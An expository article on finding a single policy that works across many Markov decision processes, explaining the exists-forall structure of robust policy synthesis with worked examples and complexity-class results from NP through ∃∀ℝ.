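# Finding One Policy for Many Markov Decision Processes: Robust Synthesis and Its Exists-Forall Structure

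## The problem: one policy, many environments

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. For example, an MDP can model a doctor choosing a treatment each week or a robot crossing a slippery floor. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s. Ecologists, economists and telecommunications engineers now use it, and it underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

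The standard theory assumes that those probabilities are known exactly, but often they aren't. Suilen, Badings and colleagues point out in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that in data-driven applications people estimate the probabilities from samples, so the estimates contain statistical error. Robust policy synthesis is one way to deal with this. It starts from a set of MDPs, any of which might describe the real situation, and looks for a single policy (a rule for picking actions) that does well enough in all of them. This is an exists-forall (∃∀) problem, because the question is whether there exists a policy such that, for all MDPs in the set, the result is good enough.

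### One known environment

An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For each state s and each action a available there, it specifies the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′ and a reward R(s, a). A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far and may randomize. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomizes. A policy that is both memoryless and deterministic assigns one action to each state.

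A policy settles the choices in an MDP and so induces a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The value of the policy is the expected total reward in that chain. If the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a target, the value is the probability of reaching the target. The value must be at least a given threshold, written ν.

A small example shows how to find the best policy. Suppose a doctor can give a patient a strong drug, which cures with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails, or a mild drug, which cures with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the patient unchanged with probability 0.5. Let v be the highest attainable probability of a cure. If the mild drug leaves the patient unchanged, the doctor faces the same choice again, and the highest attainable probability of a cure is still v. Therefore v = max(0.5, 0.3 + 0.5v), which gives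 v = 0.6. The best policy is to give the mild drug until the patient is cured or the treatment fails.

Richard Bellman's equation of 1957 does the same for every state at once:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; the drug example has no discounting, so there γ is 1. Two standard methods solve the equation by repetition. Value iteration starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side again and again. From v = 0 the drug example runs through 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575 towards 0.6. Policy iteration starts from some policy, computes its value by solving linear equations, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and stops when no switch helps. If the doctor begins with the strong drug, whose value is 0.5, a single switch to the mild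 drug would give 0.55, so the policy changes, its value turns out to be 0.6, and the method ends.

One can also hand the problem to a linear program, that is, minimize a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Take one variable v(s) for each state and minimize their sum, subject to

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) for every state s and action a.

The constraints keep v(s) at least as large as the value of each action in s, and the minimization lowers v(s) until it equals the value of some action, which is therefore optimal. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, give the version with costs in place of rewards, which maximizes instead of minimizing and reverses the inequalities. For N states and M actions, the program has N variables and NM constraints, so known algorithms solve it in time polynomial in N, M and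 the number of digits in the data.

Littman and colleagues also observed that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would yield one for MDPs. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. No such algorithm for linear programming was known at the time. OpenAI released one in November 2026, and Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes this as settling one of the two big open problems in optimization. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (2026) lists both this algorithm and a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are in effect MDPs with an opposing second player.

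A Markov decision process with N states and M actions has up to M^N memoryless deterministic policies, which is 10^100 for a hundred states and ten actions. Finding an optimal policy does not require searching through them all. Remembering the past does not help, because the future depends on it only through the current state, so a patient who is still ill after five doses of the mild drug has the same prospects as on the first day. Randomizing does not help either, since an average over actions cannot exceed the best of them. Moreover, as Littman and colleagues recall, some memoryless policy is at least as good as every other policy from every state at once, so one can improve the choice in one state without making another state worse.

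### The table of policies and environments

Now suppose that the probabilities are uncertain. The given set contains several MDPs that share their states and actions and differ in their transition probabilities, and each of these MDPs is an environment. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, picture the problem as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each environment. A cell holds a tick if the policy's value in that environment reaches ν, and a cross if it does not. To solve the robust problem is to find a row with a tick in every column, or to establish that there is none. In symbols:

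∃π ∀e : V(π, e) ≥ ν.

The robust value of a policy is its value in the worst environment for that policy. A policy solves the problem exactly when its robust value is at least ν.

Each column on its own is an ordinary MDP, and the methods above find its best row quickly, but they do not combine across columns. Suppose the two-drug example has a second population of patients, in whom the strong drug works as before but the mild drug cures with probability only 0.1, fails with probability 0.4 and changes nothing with probability 0.5. Repeated use of the mild drug cures one in five of these patients. Switching from the strong drug to the mild one therefore raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first population but lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 in the second. Policy iteration relies on switches that are always improvements, and with several environments there may be no switch that improves the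 value in all of them.

The rows of the table depend on which policies one chooses to allow. Heck and colleagues allow only memoryless deterministic policies, and they let the user exclude more through structural constraints, for instance by requiring that a small decision tree can represent the policy. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, allow policies with memory and randomization. The difference would hardly matter with a single known MDP, because a memoryless deterministic policy is optimal there. With several environments, a policy that works in all of them may exist only if memory or randomization is allowed.

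### The order of the quantifiers

The smallest interesting instance has two environments, e1 and e2, and one decision between two actions. Action a succeeds with probability 0.9 in e1 and 0.2 in e2. Action b succeeds with probability 0.3 in e1 and 0.8 in e2.

| Policy | Value in e1 | Value in e2 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a with probability 5/12, otherwise b | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

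If the decision-maker can find out the environment first, the right choice is a in e1 and b in e2. Success then has probability 0.9 in e1 and 0.8 in e2, so at least 0.8 is guaranteed. Without that knowledge, a deterministic policy must choose the same action in both environments, and the better choice, b, guarantees only 0.3.

Randomizing recovers part of the loss. If the policy plays a with probability p, its value is 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p in e1 and 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p in e2. At p = 5/12, both values equal 0.55. No policy has a better worst case, because the two values add up to 1.1 for every p, so at least one of them is 0.55 or less.

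At the threshold ν = 0.5, two sentences that differ only in the order of their quantifiers have different truth values. The sentence "for every environment there is a deterministic policy that reaches 0.5" is true, since a reaches it in e1 and b reaches it in e2. The sentence "there is a deterministic policy that reaches 0.5 in every environment" is false, since a fails in e2 and b fails in e1. In the table, the ∀∃ sentence is true if every column has a tick, and the ∃∀ sentence is true if a single row has a tick in every column. An ∃∀ sentence therefore always implies its ∀∃ counterpart, but the example shows that the converse can fail.

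If randomized policies are allowed, the ∃∀ sentence becomes true at this threshold, and any p between 1/3 and 1/2 works. At ν = 0.6 the ∀∃ sentence still holds, but no policy of any kind satisfies the ∃∀ sentence, because none can guarantee more than 0.55. Not knowing the environment lowers the best guarantee from 0.8 to 0.55. Randomizing also helps in an example by Raskin and Sankur, where a policy can succeed with probability 0.5 in both of two environments only by randomizing between two actions.

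The 0.55 is a probability over both the policy's own coin flip and the outcome of the treatment or manoeuvre. Once the coin has come up a, the chance of success in e2 is 0.2, and a doctor or an aviation regulator may reasonably refuse a guarantee of that kind. People who want one fixed, inspectable rule have a reason to insist on deterministic policies, although doing so here lowers the guarantee from 0.55 to 0.3.

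The example has a single decision, so no outcome can reveal the environment before that decision is made. When decisions recur, earlier outcomes give evidence about the true environment, and a policy that remembers them may do better than any memoryless one.

### Three ways to describe the set

The table is only an illustration, and nobody writes it out for a realistic problem. An algorithm instead receives a description of the policies and a description of the environments. Descriptions of the environments come in three kinds.

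Raskin and Sankur study an explicit set of environments, which they model as a multi-environment MDP (MEMDP). This is a finite list of MDPs over the same states, one of which is the true one and stays fixed. Their example is a set of guidelines for a medical treatment that has to work for two populations of patients, each with its own stochastic model, when no diagnosis can establish which population a patient belongs to. The therapy may react to how the patient responds, but it has to bring the patient to a good state with high probability in either case. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) states the general requirement as a single strategy that succeeds with probability at least α in every environment, without information about which environment it is running in.

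Lists of environments arise in other ways too. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) considers a journey with four possible environments, in which there is an accident, a strike, both or neither. The traveller wants one strategy with a guarantee in each. If strikes and accidents are rare, one can instead model them in a single MDP by adjusting its probabilities, for example by lowering the chance of moving forward on the highway. This is simpler, but it gives only an average. In the two-action example, equal weights on e1 and e2 give both a and b an average success probability of 0.55, even though a drops to 0.2 in one environment and b to 0.3 in the other.

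The models in the list may also come from experts who disagree. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) discusses this case and maximizes the worst reward across the experts' models. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the decision-maker receives only imperfect signals of the state. The paper notes that if one expert uses much larger rewards than the others, the scale alone can bias the robust policy. This caveat applies to every worst-case comparison of rewards, but not to success probabilities. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives recommender systems and robot navigation as further applications. In these too, one environment is selected before execution and remains fixed.

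A symbolic set replaces the list with finitely many discrete parameters and a logical formula over them. The accident and the strike are two switches, which give four environments. Thirty switches would give more than a billion, and the description would still fit on a page. Heck and colleagues explain their version with a beetle in a small grid that has to reach a target in the north-east corner. A fountain in the middle sprays the beetle in a random direction. The beetle must move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles. Four controllable parameters describe the policy, one direction for each of four colours. Two uncontrollable parameters describe the environment by giving the coordinates of the starting cell, which a formula restricts to three possible cells. With four directions, that makes 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 = 192 policies and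 three environments, or 576 entries in the table.

A colored MDP represents this compactly as a single MDP whose actions are labeled with the parameter values under which they are available. Fixing all the parameters leaves exactly one action in each state, which gives the Markov chain of one cell. Fixing only some of them leaves several actions, which gives an MDP that covers many cells together. The robust problem is to decide whether there is an assignment to the controllable parameters such that, for every permitted assignment to the uncontrollable ones, the induced chain has value at least ν.

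A continuous set has real-valued parameters under constraints, so it generally contains infinitely many environments. This is the usual setting in the robust MDP literature that Suilen and colleagues survey. It suits probabilities estimated from data, because an estimate with an error margin is an interval. In one of their examples, the uncertain probabilities each range freely between 0.1 and 0.9. In another, the probability of a certain move under action b must be twice the corresponding probability under action a, which links the parameters. Much depends on whether such links exist between different states or actions, a question called rectangularity.

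In an interval MDP, each transition probability has its own interval. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute controllers that meet a success probability or expected reward under all admissible transition probabilities, on instances with hundreds of thousands of states. These controllers allow several actions in a state where the guarantee permits it. So infinitely many environments can be handled if they are regular enough. Without that regularity, the question becomes an ∃∀ formula over the real numbers. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) formulates a closely related problem this way, with real-valued policy tables under the existential quantifier and real-valued transition probabilities under the universal one.

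### Four complexity classes

We measure how hard these problems are by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, using four classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every no answer does. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and it includes the other three classes.

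Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The robust problem is similar. A policy proposed for a short list of environments is easy to check, with one Markov chain per environment. When the set of environments is symbolic, even the check can be laborious, because a policy that fails in just one of a billion environments is not a solution.

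A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. (For P, the definition uses a weaker kind of reduction.) No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, still open in December 2026. But an NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, has an algorithm faster than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that this gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

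A single known MDP is the easy case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving one is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time but probably gains little from massive parallelism. They also proved that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. An unknown but fixed environment is a special case of partial observation, in which the decision-maker sees everything except which environment it is in. Raskin and Sankur found that this special case is in some respects much more tractable than the general one, but that the version with a numerical threshold is NP-hard even for two environments.

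## Why the order of the quantifiers makes the problem hard

Finding an optimal policy for one known environment takes polynomial time. In the ∀∃ question, each environment is an ordinary MDP that can be solved separately, so the only difficulty is going through all the environments. The ∃∀ question can be harder, and how much harder depends on how the set of environments is described. Memoryless policies are enough to show this difference, so "policy" here means a memoryless policy unless stated otherwise.

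### A list of environments

Suppose the environments are given as a list. Checking a policy means evaluating one Markov chain per environment, and we find the value of a chain with N states by solving N linear equations in N unknowns. A deterministic policy is also short to write down, so it can serve as the certificate for a yes answer, and the deterministic problem is in NP. The ∀∃ question for the same list is in P, because we can answer it by solving one linear program per environment.

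A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the ∃∀ question is NP-hard. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes all of its clauses true. Each clause joins three literals by "or", as in "x or not y or z", where a literal is a variable or its negation. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) turns such a formula into a robust problem with one environment per clause. Each variable has a state with two actions, "true" and "false", and each clause has a state with three actions, one for each of its literals. In the environment for a given clause, the process goes to that clause's state, where the policy picks a literal. The process then moves to the state of that literal's variable, where the policy picks true or false, and it succeeds if this pick makes the literal true.

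Each of these environments is easy to win on its own, because a single clause is easy to satisfy. But all the environments share the variable states, and a memoryless policy's choices there cannot depend on which clause the process came from. A deterministic memoryless policy therefore gives each variable one truth value for all clauses, and it wins in every environment exactly when those values satisfy the whole formula.

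Randomizing does not help much. Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula, and take any randomized policy. Call a variable true if the policy picks "true" in that variable's state with probability above 1/2, and false otherwise. Since this assignment does not satisfy the formula, some clause has three false literals. The policy makes each of those literals true with probability at most 1/2, so it succeeds in that clause's environment with probability at most 1/2, whichever literal it picks. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy has robust value 1. The best robust value is either 1 or at most 1/2, so an algorithm that always came within 0.49 of the optimum would solve 3-SAT.

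A small example has the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", with two literals each for brevity. Each of the four deterministic assignments violates exactly one clause, so every deterministic policy has robust value 0. A policy that flips a fair coin for each variable gets 1/2 in all four environments, and no policy has a higher robust value.

The choice of a literal affects the size of this gap. If the process instead visited the three variable states of a clause in turn and succeeded at the first true literal, a policy that flips fair coins would succeed with probability 7/8 in every environment, whatever the formula. An algorithm would have to distinguish a success probability of 7/8 from 1.

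Kitamura and colleagues consider discounted costs of at most 1 per step. They prove that, for any fixed discount factor γ, finding a policy whose worst-case cost is within ε of the optimum is NP-hard for every ε below 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that bound is about 3.6, while no policy can cost more than 10 in total. Earlier proofs concerned exact optima, deterministic policies or the difficulty of evaluating a policy. In this reduction, a program can evaluate any policy quickly, so the hardness comes from searching for a policy.

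Costs can also link the environments. Kitamura and colleagues consider a set in which the transitions vary independently for each state and action, which usually makes the problem easy, and add a finite list of possible cost functions, again one per clause. The cost function for clause m assigns 1/(2 − γ) to that clause's state and zero to the other clause states, so the worst case for the policy under that function is to start at clause m. For γ = 0.9, starting there costs at least 9.09 in total, and starting at any other clause costs at most 9. The 3-SAT argument therefore still works, with a smaller margin of about 0.37 at this γ. The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies several cost limits at once under uncertain transitions.

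### Two environments are enough

The 3-SAT reduction needs one environment per clause, but Raskin and Sankur prove hardness with two environments. They start from the product-partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal products. For example, the list 2, 3, 6 can be split into 2, 3 and 6, since 2 · 3 = 6.

The MDP is a chain with one state for each number and the goal at the end. In the state for v, the policy chooses action a or b. In environment 1, a moves the process forward with probability 1/v and otherwise ends it in a failure state, while b always moves it forward. In environment 2, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A deterministic policy splits the numbers into those where it plays a and those where it plays b. Its success probability in environment 1 is 1 divided by the product of the first group, and in environment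 2 it is 1 divided by the product of the second. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6, there are eight such policies.

| Numbers at which the policy plays a | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2, 6 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 3, 6 | 1/18 | 1/2 | 1/18 |
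| 2, 3, 6 | 1/36 | 1 | 1/36 |

The two success probabilities in each row multiply to 1/36, because each number counts in exactly one of the two environments. The smaller is therefore at most 1/6, and equals 1/6 only if both do. So some deterministic policy reaches the threshold 1/6 exactly when the numbers can be split into two groups with equal products. The list 4, 9 also has product 36, but it has no such split, and its best robust value is 1/9.

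For randomized policies, the answer to this question is always yes. Flipping a fair coin in each state to choose the action moves the process forward with probability (1 + 1/v)/2, which is never less than the square root of 1/v. For the numbers 2, 3, 6, this policy succeeds with probability 7/24 in both environments. A policy that flips one coin at the start and then plays either always a or always b has a higher success probability, 37/72 in both environments, and needs one bit of memory.

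Raskin and Sankur therefore make the failure state the target. For 2, 3, 6, the policy must now reach that state with probability at least 5/6 in both environments, so it may reach the end of the chain with probability at most 1/6 in each. The two probabilities of reaching the end can then add up to at most 1/3. Any policy on this chain, with or without memory, amounts to a weighted average of the eight deterministic ones. In the table, the two probabilities in each row add up to 37/36, 20/36, 15/36 and 12/36. Only the even splits have the smallest sum, 12/36 or 1/3, so an average can be that low only if it consists of even splits alone. In general, two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. Averaging, which made the original question trivial, therefore can't make up for the lack of an even split, and the problem is NP-hard for every class of policy.

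Raskin and Sankur also prove that a gap version of the problem is NP-hard, so approximation is hard too. In this version, an algorithm must answer yes if some policy reaches the thresholds and no if every policy misses one of them by more than ε, and it may give either answer in between. However, the range they state for ε is too wide. For a list of numbers with product V, their lemma allows any ε below 1/(4√V). Take the list 25 and 36, so that V = 900 and 1/√V = 1/30. These numbers can't be split into two groups with equal products, but a policy that flips one coin to choose between the two ways of separating them reaches the end of the chain with probability (1/25 + 1/36)/2 = 61/1800 in both environments. This exceeds 1/30 by only 1/1800, while the lemma implies an excess of more than 1/120.

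A margin of 1/(2V) works. If V is a perfect square and the two products P and Q differ, then P + Q is a whole number greater than 2√V, so it is at least 2√V + 1. Dividing by V shows that the two probabilities add up to at least 2/√V + 1/V, so one of them is at least 1/(2V) too high. The gap problem therefore remains NP-hard, but the ε for which this argument proves hardness shrinks quickly as the list of numbers grows. For ten numbers near a thousand, it is about 10^−30. Unless P = NP, this rules out an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of digits of precision, but not a fast algorithm for two environments that is accurate to three digits. The 3-SAT reduction does rule out fast algorithms with a fixed error, but it needs a growing number of environments.

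A similar result, using sums, holds for expected costs instead of success probabilities. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the set-partition problem, which asks whether a list of weights splits into two groups with equal sums. For each weight, the policy picks one of two actions. One incurs the weight as a cost only in environment 1, and the other only in environment 2. With weights 1, 2 and 3, a deterministic policy can hold the worst-case cost to 3, half the total, because 1 + 2 = 3. Coin flips would achieve half the total for any weights, so Li adds a second decision that raises the expected cost of using them.

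For a weight w, the process first passes a state A. Action L leads from there to a state B, which costs w, in environment 1, and bypasses B in environment 2. Action R does the opposite. At B the policy chooses between L and R again, and this time L costs one extra unit in environment 1 and R costs one extra unit in environment 2. If the policy plays L with probability x at A and y at B, its expected costs for this weight are x(w + y) in environment 1 and (1 − x)(w + 1 − y) in environment 2. They add up to

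w + xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

The extra terms vanish only if x = 1 and y = 0, or x = 0 and y = 1. A policy that visits B in only one environment can avoid the extra cost there, but a policy that randomizes at A visits B in both, and no choice at B avoids the extra cost in both. The worst-case cost therefore equals half the total weight only if the policy is deterministic and the weights split evenly, so the problem is also NP-hard for randomized policies.

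This second construction depends on the policy having no memory. The transitions are deterministic and differ between the environments, so the first move reveals the true environment, and a policy that remembered it could avoid every later cost. In the product-partition chain, the history does not reveal the environment, because a process that has not yet failed has only moved forward, so the policy can react only to its position.

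Li traces the hardness to what the paper calls the static formulation, in which nature fixes the environment before the process starts. In the dynamic formulation, nature picks the transitions anew at each step, knowing the history. Backward induction solves this version, in polynomial time for suitable convex sets, but it is a different problem. In the simple set-partition example, a nature that can switch environments at each step can make a deterministic policy incur every weight, so for weights 1, 2, 3 the worst-case cost rises from 3 to 6.

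### Discrete parameters

The list of environments grows quickly when several things can vary independently. Thirty switches give more than a billion environments, so a program that checks a thousand Markov chains per second would need over twelve days to test one policy. Testing a policy is now a hard problem in itself. It belongs to coNP because a failing policy has a short certificate, a setting of the switches for which it fails. Anyone given that setting can confirm the failure by solving one Markov chain.

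Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) prove the matching lower bound in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*. In their models, transition probabilities are expressions in parameters, and several states may use the same parameter. They show that if the parameters can only be 0 or 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether some setting lets a Markov chain reach a given state, even if the chain has no cycles. If that state represents failure, it is therefore coNP-complete to decide whether a given policy is safe in every environment.

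A problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ if its answer is yes exactly when there is a short x such that, for all short y, the pair (x, y) passes a polynomial-time check. Without y, this would be the definition of NP. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. The robust problem for deterministic policies and a symbolic set fits the definition of Σ₂ᵖ, where x is the policy being sought, y is the setting of the environment's parameters on which it is tested, and the check computes the value of one Markov chain.

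The problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, by a short reduction from the standard complete problem for Σ₂ᵖ. That problem asks whether there are truth values x such that a formula φ(x, y) is true for all truth values y. We can assume that φ is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of literals. The policy's parameters stand for x and the environment's parameters for y, and a chain of states tests the literals of each term one by one. If every literal in a term is true, the process succeeds. If a literal is false, the process moves to the start of the next term, or fails if there are no terms left. For any x and y, the process therefore succeeds exactly when φ(x, y) is true, so a policy with robust value 1 exists exactly when some x makes φ true for all y.

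Take φ = "(x and y) or (not x and not y)". Its table of policies and environments is:

| | y true | y false |
|---|---|---|
| x true | ✓ | ✗ |
| x false | ✗ | ✓ |

Every column has a tick, so the ∀∃ sentence holds, but no row is full, so no robust policy exists. With the formula "(x and y) or (x and not y)" instead, the row for x true is full and a robust policy exists. Every entry is 0 or 1, so a deterministic policy's robust value is also 0 or 1, and approximation is no easier here than an exact solution.

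The derivation needs x to have the same value in every state that tests it. A colored MDP can require this, just as the beetle had to move in the same direction on all tiles of one colour. An ordinary policy could answer "true" in one state and "false" in another, but extra environments can prevent that. For every two states that test x and each truth value b, one environment visits one of the states and, if the policy answers b there, goes on to the other. The process fails only if the policy does not answer b in the second state. A policy that succeeds in all of these environments is consistent, and their number is polynomial, so one more discrete parameter can select among them. The problem is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary deterministic policies too. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* also gives a Σ₂ᵖ-completeness result for deterministic policies,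 but for regret instead of value.

The order of the quantifiers raises the complexity from coNP to Σ₂ᵖ. If the policy may depend on y, each setting of y leaves an ordinary MDP that a linear program can solve. A single setting whose MDP misses the threshold refutes the ∀∃ sentence, so the ∀∃ question is only coNP-complete. The difference matters in practice because a program that solves logical formulas can take an NP problem as one formula of moderate size. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, no such translation exists unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, and the obvious way to write the problem as one formula includes a copy of the Markov chain for each of the billion environments.

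### Real parameters

In a continuous set, the parameters are real numbers. Junges and colleagues give the example of simulating a die by flipping coins. With a fair coin, each face comes up with probability 1/6. Alternating between two biased coins, with heads probabilities 2/5 and 7/10, lowers the probability of the face "two" to 1/10. Checking whether "two" comes up often enough for every bias between 2/5 and 3/5 involves infinitely many environments. The same coin is flipped at many states, so changing its bias changes the transition probabilities at all of them.

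Three complexity classes describe such questions, each named for the quantifiers it uses. A problem is in ∃ℝ if it reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The corresponding question for ∀ℝ is whether a polynomial condition holds for all real values of its variables, and for ∃∀ℝ it is whether there are real numbers x such that the condition holds for all real y. ∃ℝ contains NP, since the equation x² = x forces a variable to be 0 or 1, and all three classes lie within PSPACE. Nobody knows whether ∃ℝ is larger than NP. A solution is not always a usable certificate, because it can be irrational or extremely long. For example, starting from 1/2 and squaring forty times gives a number with about a trillion binary digits.

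Polynomials enter robust problems through chains of uncertain steps. If a process survives one step with probability x and the next with probability y, it survives both with probability xy. The probability of surviving d steps is then a product of d parameters, and choosing randomly between several chains gives a weighted sum of such products. If success instead means dropping out somewhere along the chain, its probability is one minus the product, so terms can also have negative signs.

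For instance, let a process enter one of three branches with probability 1/3 each. In one branch, it succeeds if it survives two steps, each with probability x. In another, it succeeds if it drops out of a single step that it would survive with probability x. In the remaining branch, it succeeds with probability 1/4. The total is

(x² + (1 − x) + 1/4)/3 = ((x − 1/2)² + 1)/3.

This is at least 1/3 for every x, because a square is never negative. The worst environment is x = 1/2. Testing only the extremes, x = 0 and x = 1, would suggest a robust value of 5/12. The answer depends on a polynomial because the three uncertain steps share a parameter. If they had separate parameters, each step could be as bad as possible independently of the others, and the value would drop to 1/12.

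This example involves no decisions, yet finding its robust value means minimizing a polynomial. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios* uses the general construction, with payoffs in place of success probabilities, to show that comparing two given policies is ∀ℝ-complete when linear constraints may link the uncertain probabilities. One of the two policies in the proof collects no payoff, so the comparison reduces to whether the other policy's value stays on one side of zero in every environment. Testing a single policy against a threshold is therefore also ∀ℝ-complete.

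Kitamura and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with proving that evaluating one policy, even approximately, is NP-hard for general sets. Junges and colleagues had already proved that deciding whether some parameter values give a Markov chain a success probability of at least 1/2 is ∃ℝ-complete. But a policy misses a threshold when its value is strictly below that threshold, and for strict inequalities Junges and colleagues proved only NP-hardness.

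One of their constructions, taken from Chonev, makes a continuous parameter act as a switch. The process goes up with probability x and down with probability 1 − x, then survives with probability x if it went up and 1 − x if it went down. Its total survival probability is x² + (1 − x)², which is 1 if x is 0 or 1 and less than 1 in between. If nature must make survival certain, it has to set x to 0 or 1, and the hardness of 3-SAT carries over.

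The number of parameters matters more than the number of states. Junges and colleagues report that, for any fixed number of parameters, a program can settle the question for a Markov chain in polynomial time. A model with a thousand states and two uncertain quantities is therefore tractable in principle. When the number of parameters is fixed, testing a deterministic policy is in P, which puts the search for one back in NP.

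Real numbers also come in on the policy's side, since a randomized policy is a table of probabilities. This settles the exact class for a list of environments, by another derivation. Consider a system of equations of the forms xy = z, x + y = z and x = 1/2, with all unknowns between 0 and 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete. Give every unknown a state with the actions "yes" and "no", and let the unknown be the probability of "yes". For the equation xy = z, add an environment that begins with a fair coin. On heads, the process visits the states for x and y and succeeds if both answers are "yes". On tails, it visits the state for z and succeeds if the answer is "no". The success probability is

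xy/2 + (1 − z)/2,

which is at least 1/2 exactly if xy ≥ z. A second environment with success and failure exchanged requires xy ≤ z. Similar pairs of environments express the other two forms, and also the equality of two unknowns, which helps when an equation contains the same unknown twice. A randomized policy with robust value at least 1/2 exists exactly if the system has a solution. Conversely, one can write the search for a randomized policy as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, in which the unknowns are the policy's probabilities and its values in each environment. So the problem is ∃ℝ-complete for a list. If ∃ℝ is indeed larger than NP, allowing policies to randomize makes the problem harder, even though it can only improve the best robust value.

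Combining the two derivations shows that the robust problem is ∃∀ℝ-complete. The reduction starts from the ∃∀ℝ-complete problem of deciding whether there are numbers x between 0 and 1 such that F(x, y) ≥ 0 for all y between 0 and 1, where F is a polynomial. Chains of steps represent F, with the policy deciding the steps for x and the environment deciding those for y. Each occurrence of an x in F has its own state, and finitely many additional environments force the policy to use the same value in all states for the same x. A randomized policy that reaches the threshold then exists exactly if the required x exists, so the robust problem is ∃∀ℝ-hard. It is also in ∃∀ℝ because it has the form "there is a policy table such that for all transition probabilities". The set of environments in this argument consists of a continuous family and some isolated environments. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios*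 proves ∃∀ℝ-completeness for sets described by linear inequalities, but for the task of finding several policies at once, with regret as the measure.

The continuous problem also becomes easier when the quantifiers are reversed. Junges and colleagues show that deciding whether some parameter values make every policy miss a threshold is ∃ℝ-complete. The ∀∃ question is the complement of this one, so it is ∀ℝ-complete and no harder than testing a single policy.

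### The results side by side

All of these results depend on a set that links different states or is a coupled list. If nature may choose the probabilities independently for each state and action, a deterministic policy is easy to test, and the search for one is in NP, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves for sets described by linear inequalities. The complexity classes for linked sets and memoryless policies are as follows. An asterisk marks a result that rests on one of the derivations above.

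| Set of environments | Policy may depend on the environment (∀∃) | Test one given policy | Find a deterministic policy (∃∀) | Find a randomized policy (∃∀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two environments | P | P | NP-complete (Raskin and Sankur; Li) | NP-hard (Raskin and Sankur; Li), in ∃ℝ |
| List of any length | P | P | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete*; NP-hard to approximate within a fixed error (Kitamura and colleagues) |
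| Discrete parameters | coNP-complete* | coNP-complete (Junges and colleagues) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete* | hard for coNP and ∃ℝ*, in ∃∀ℝ |
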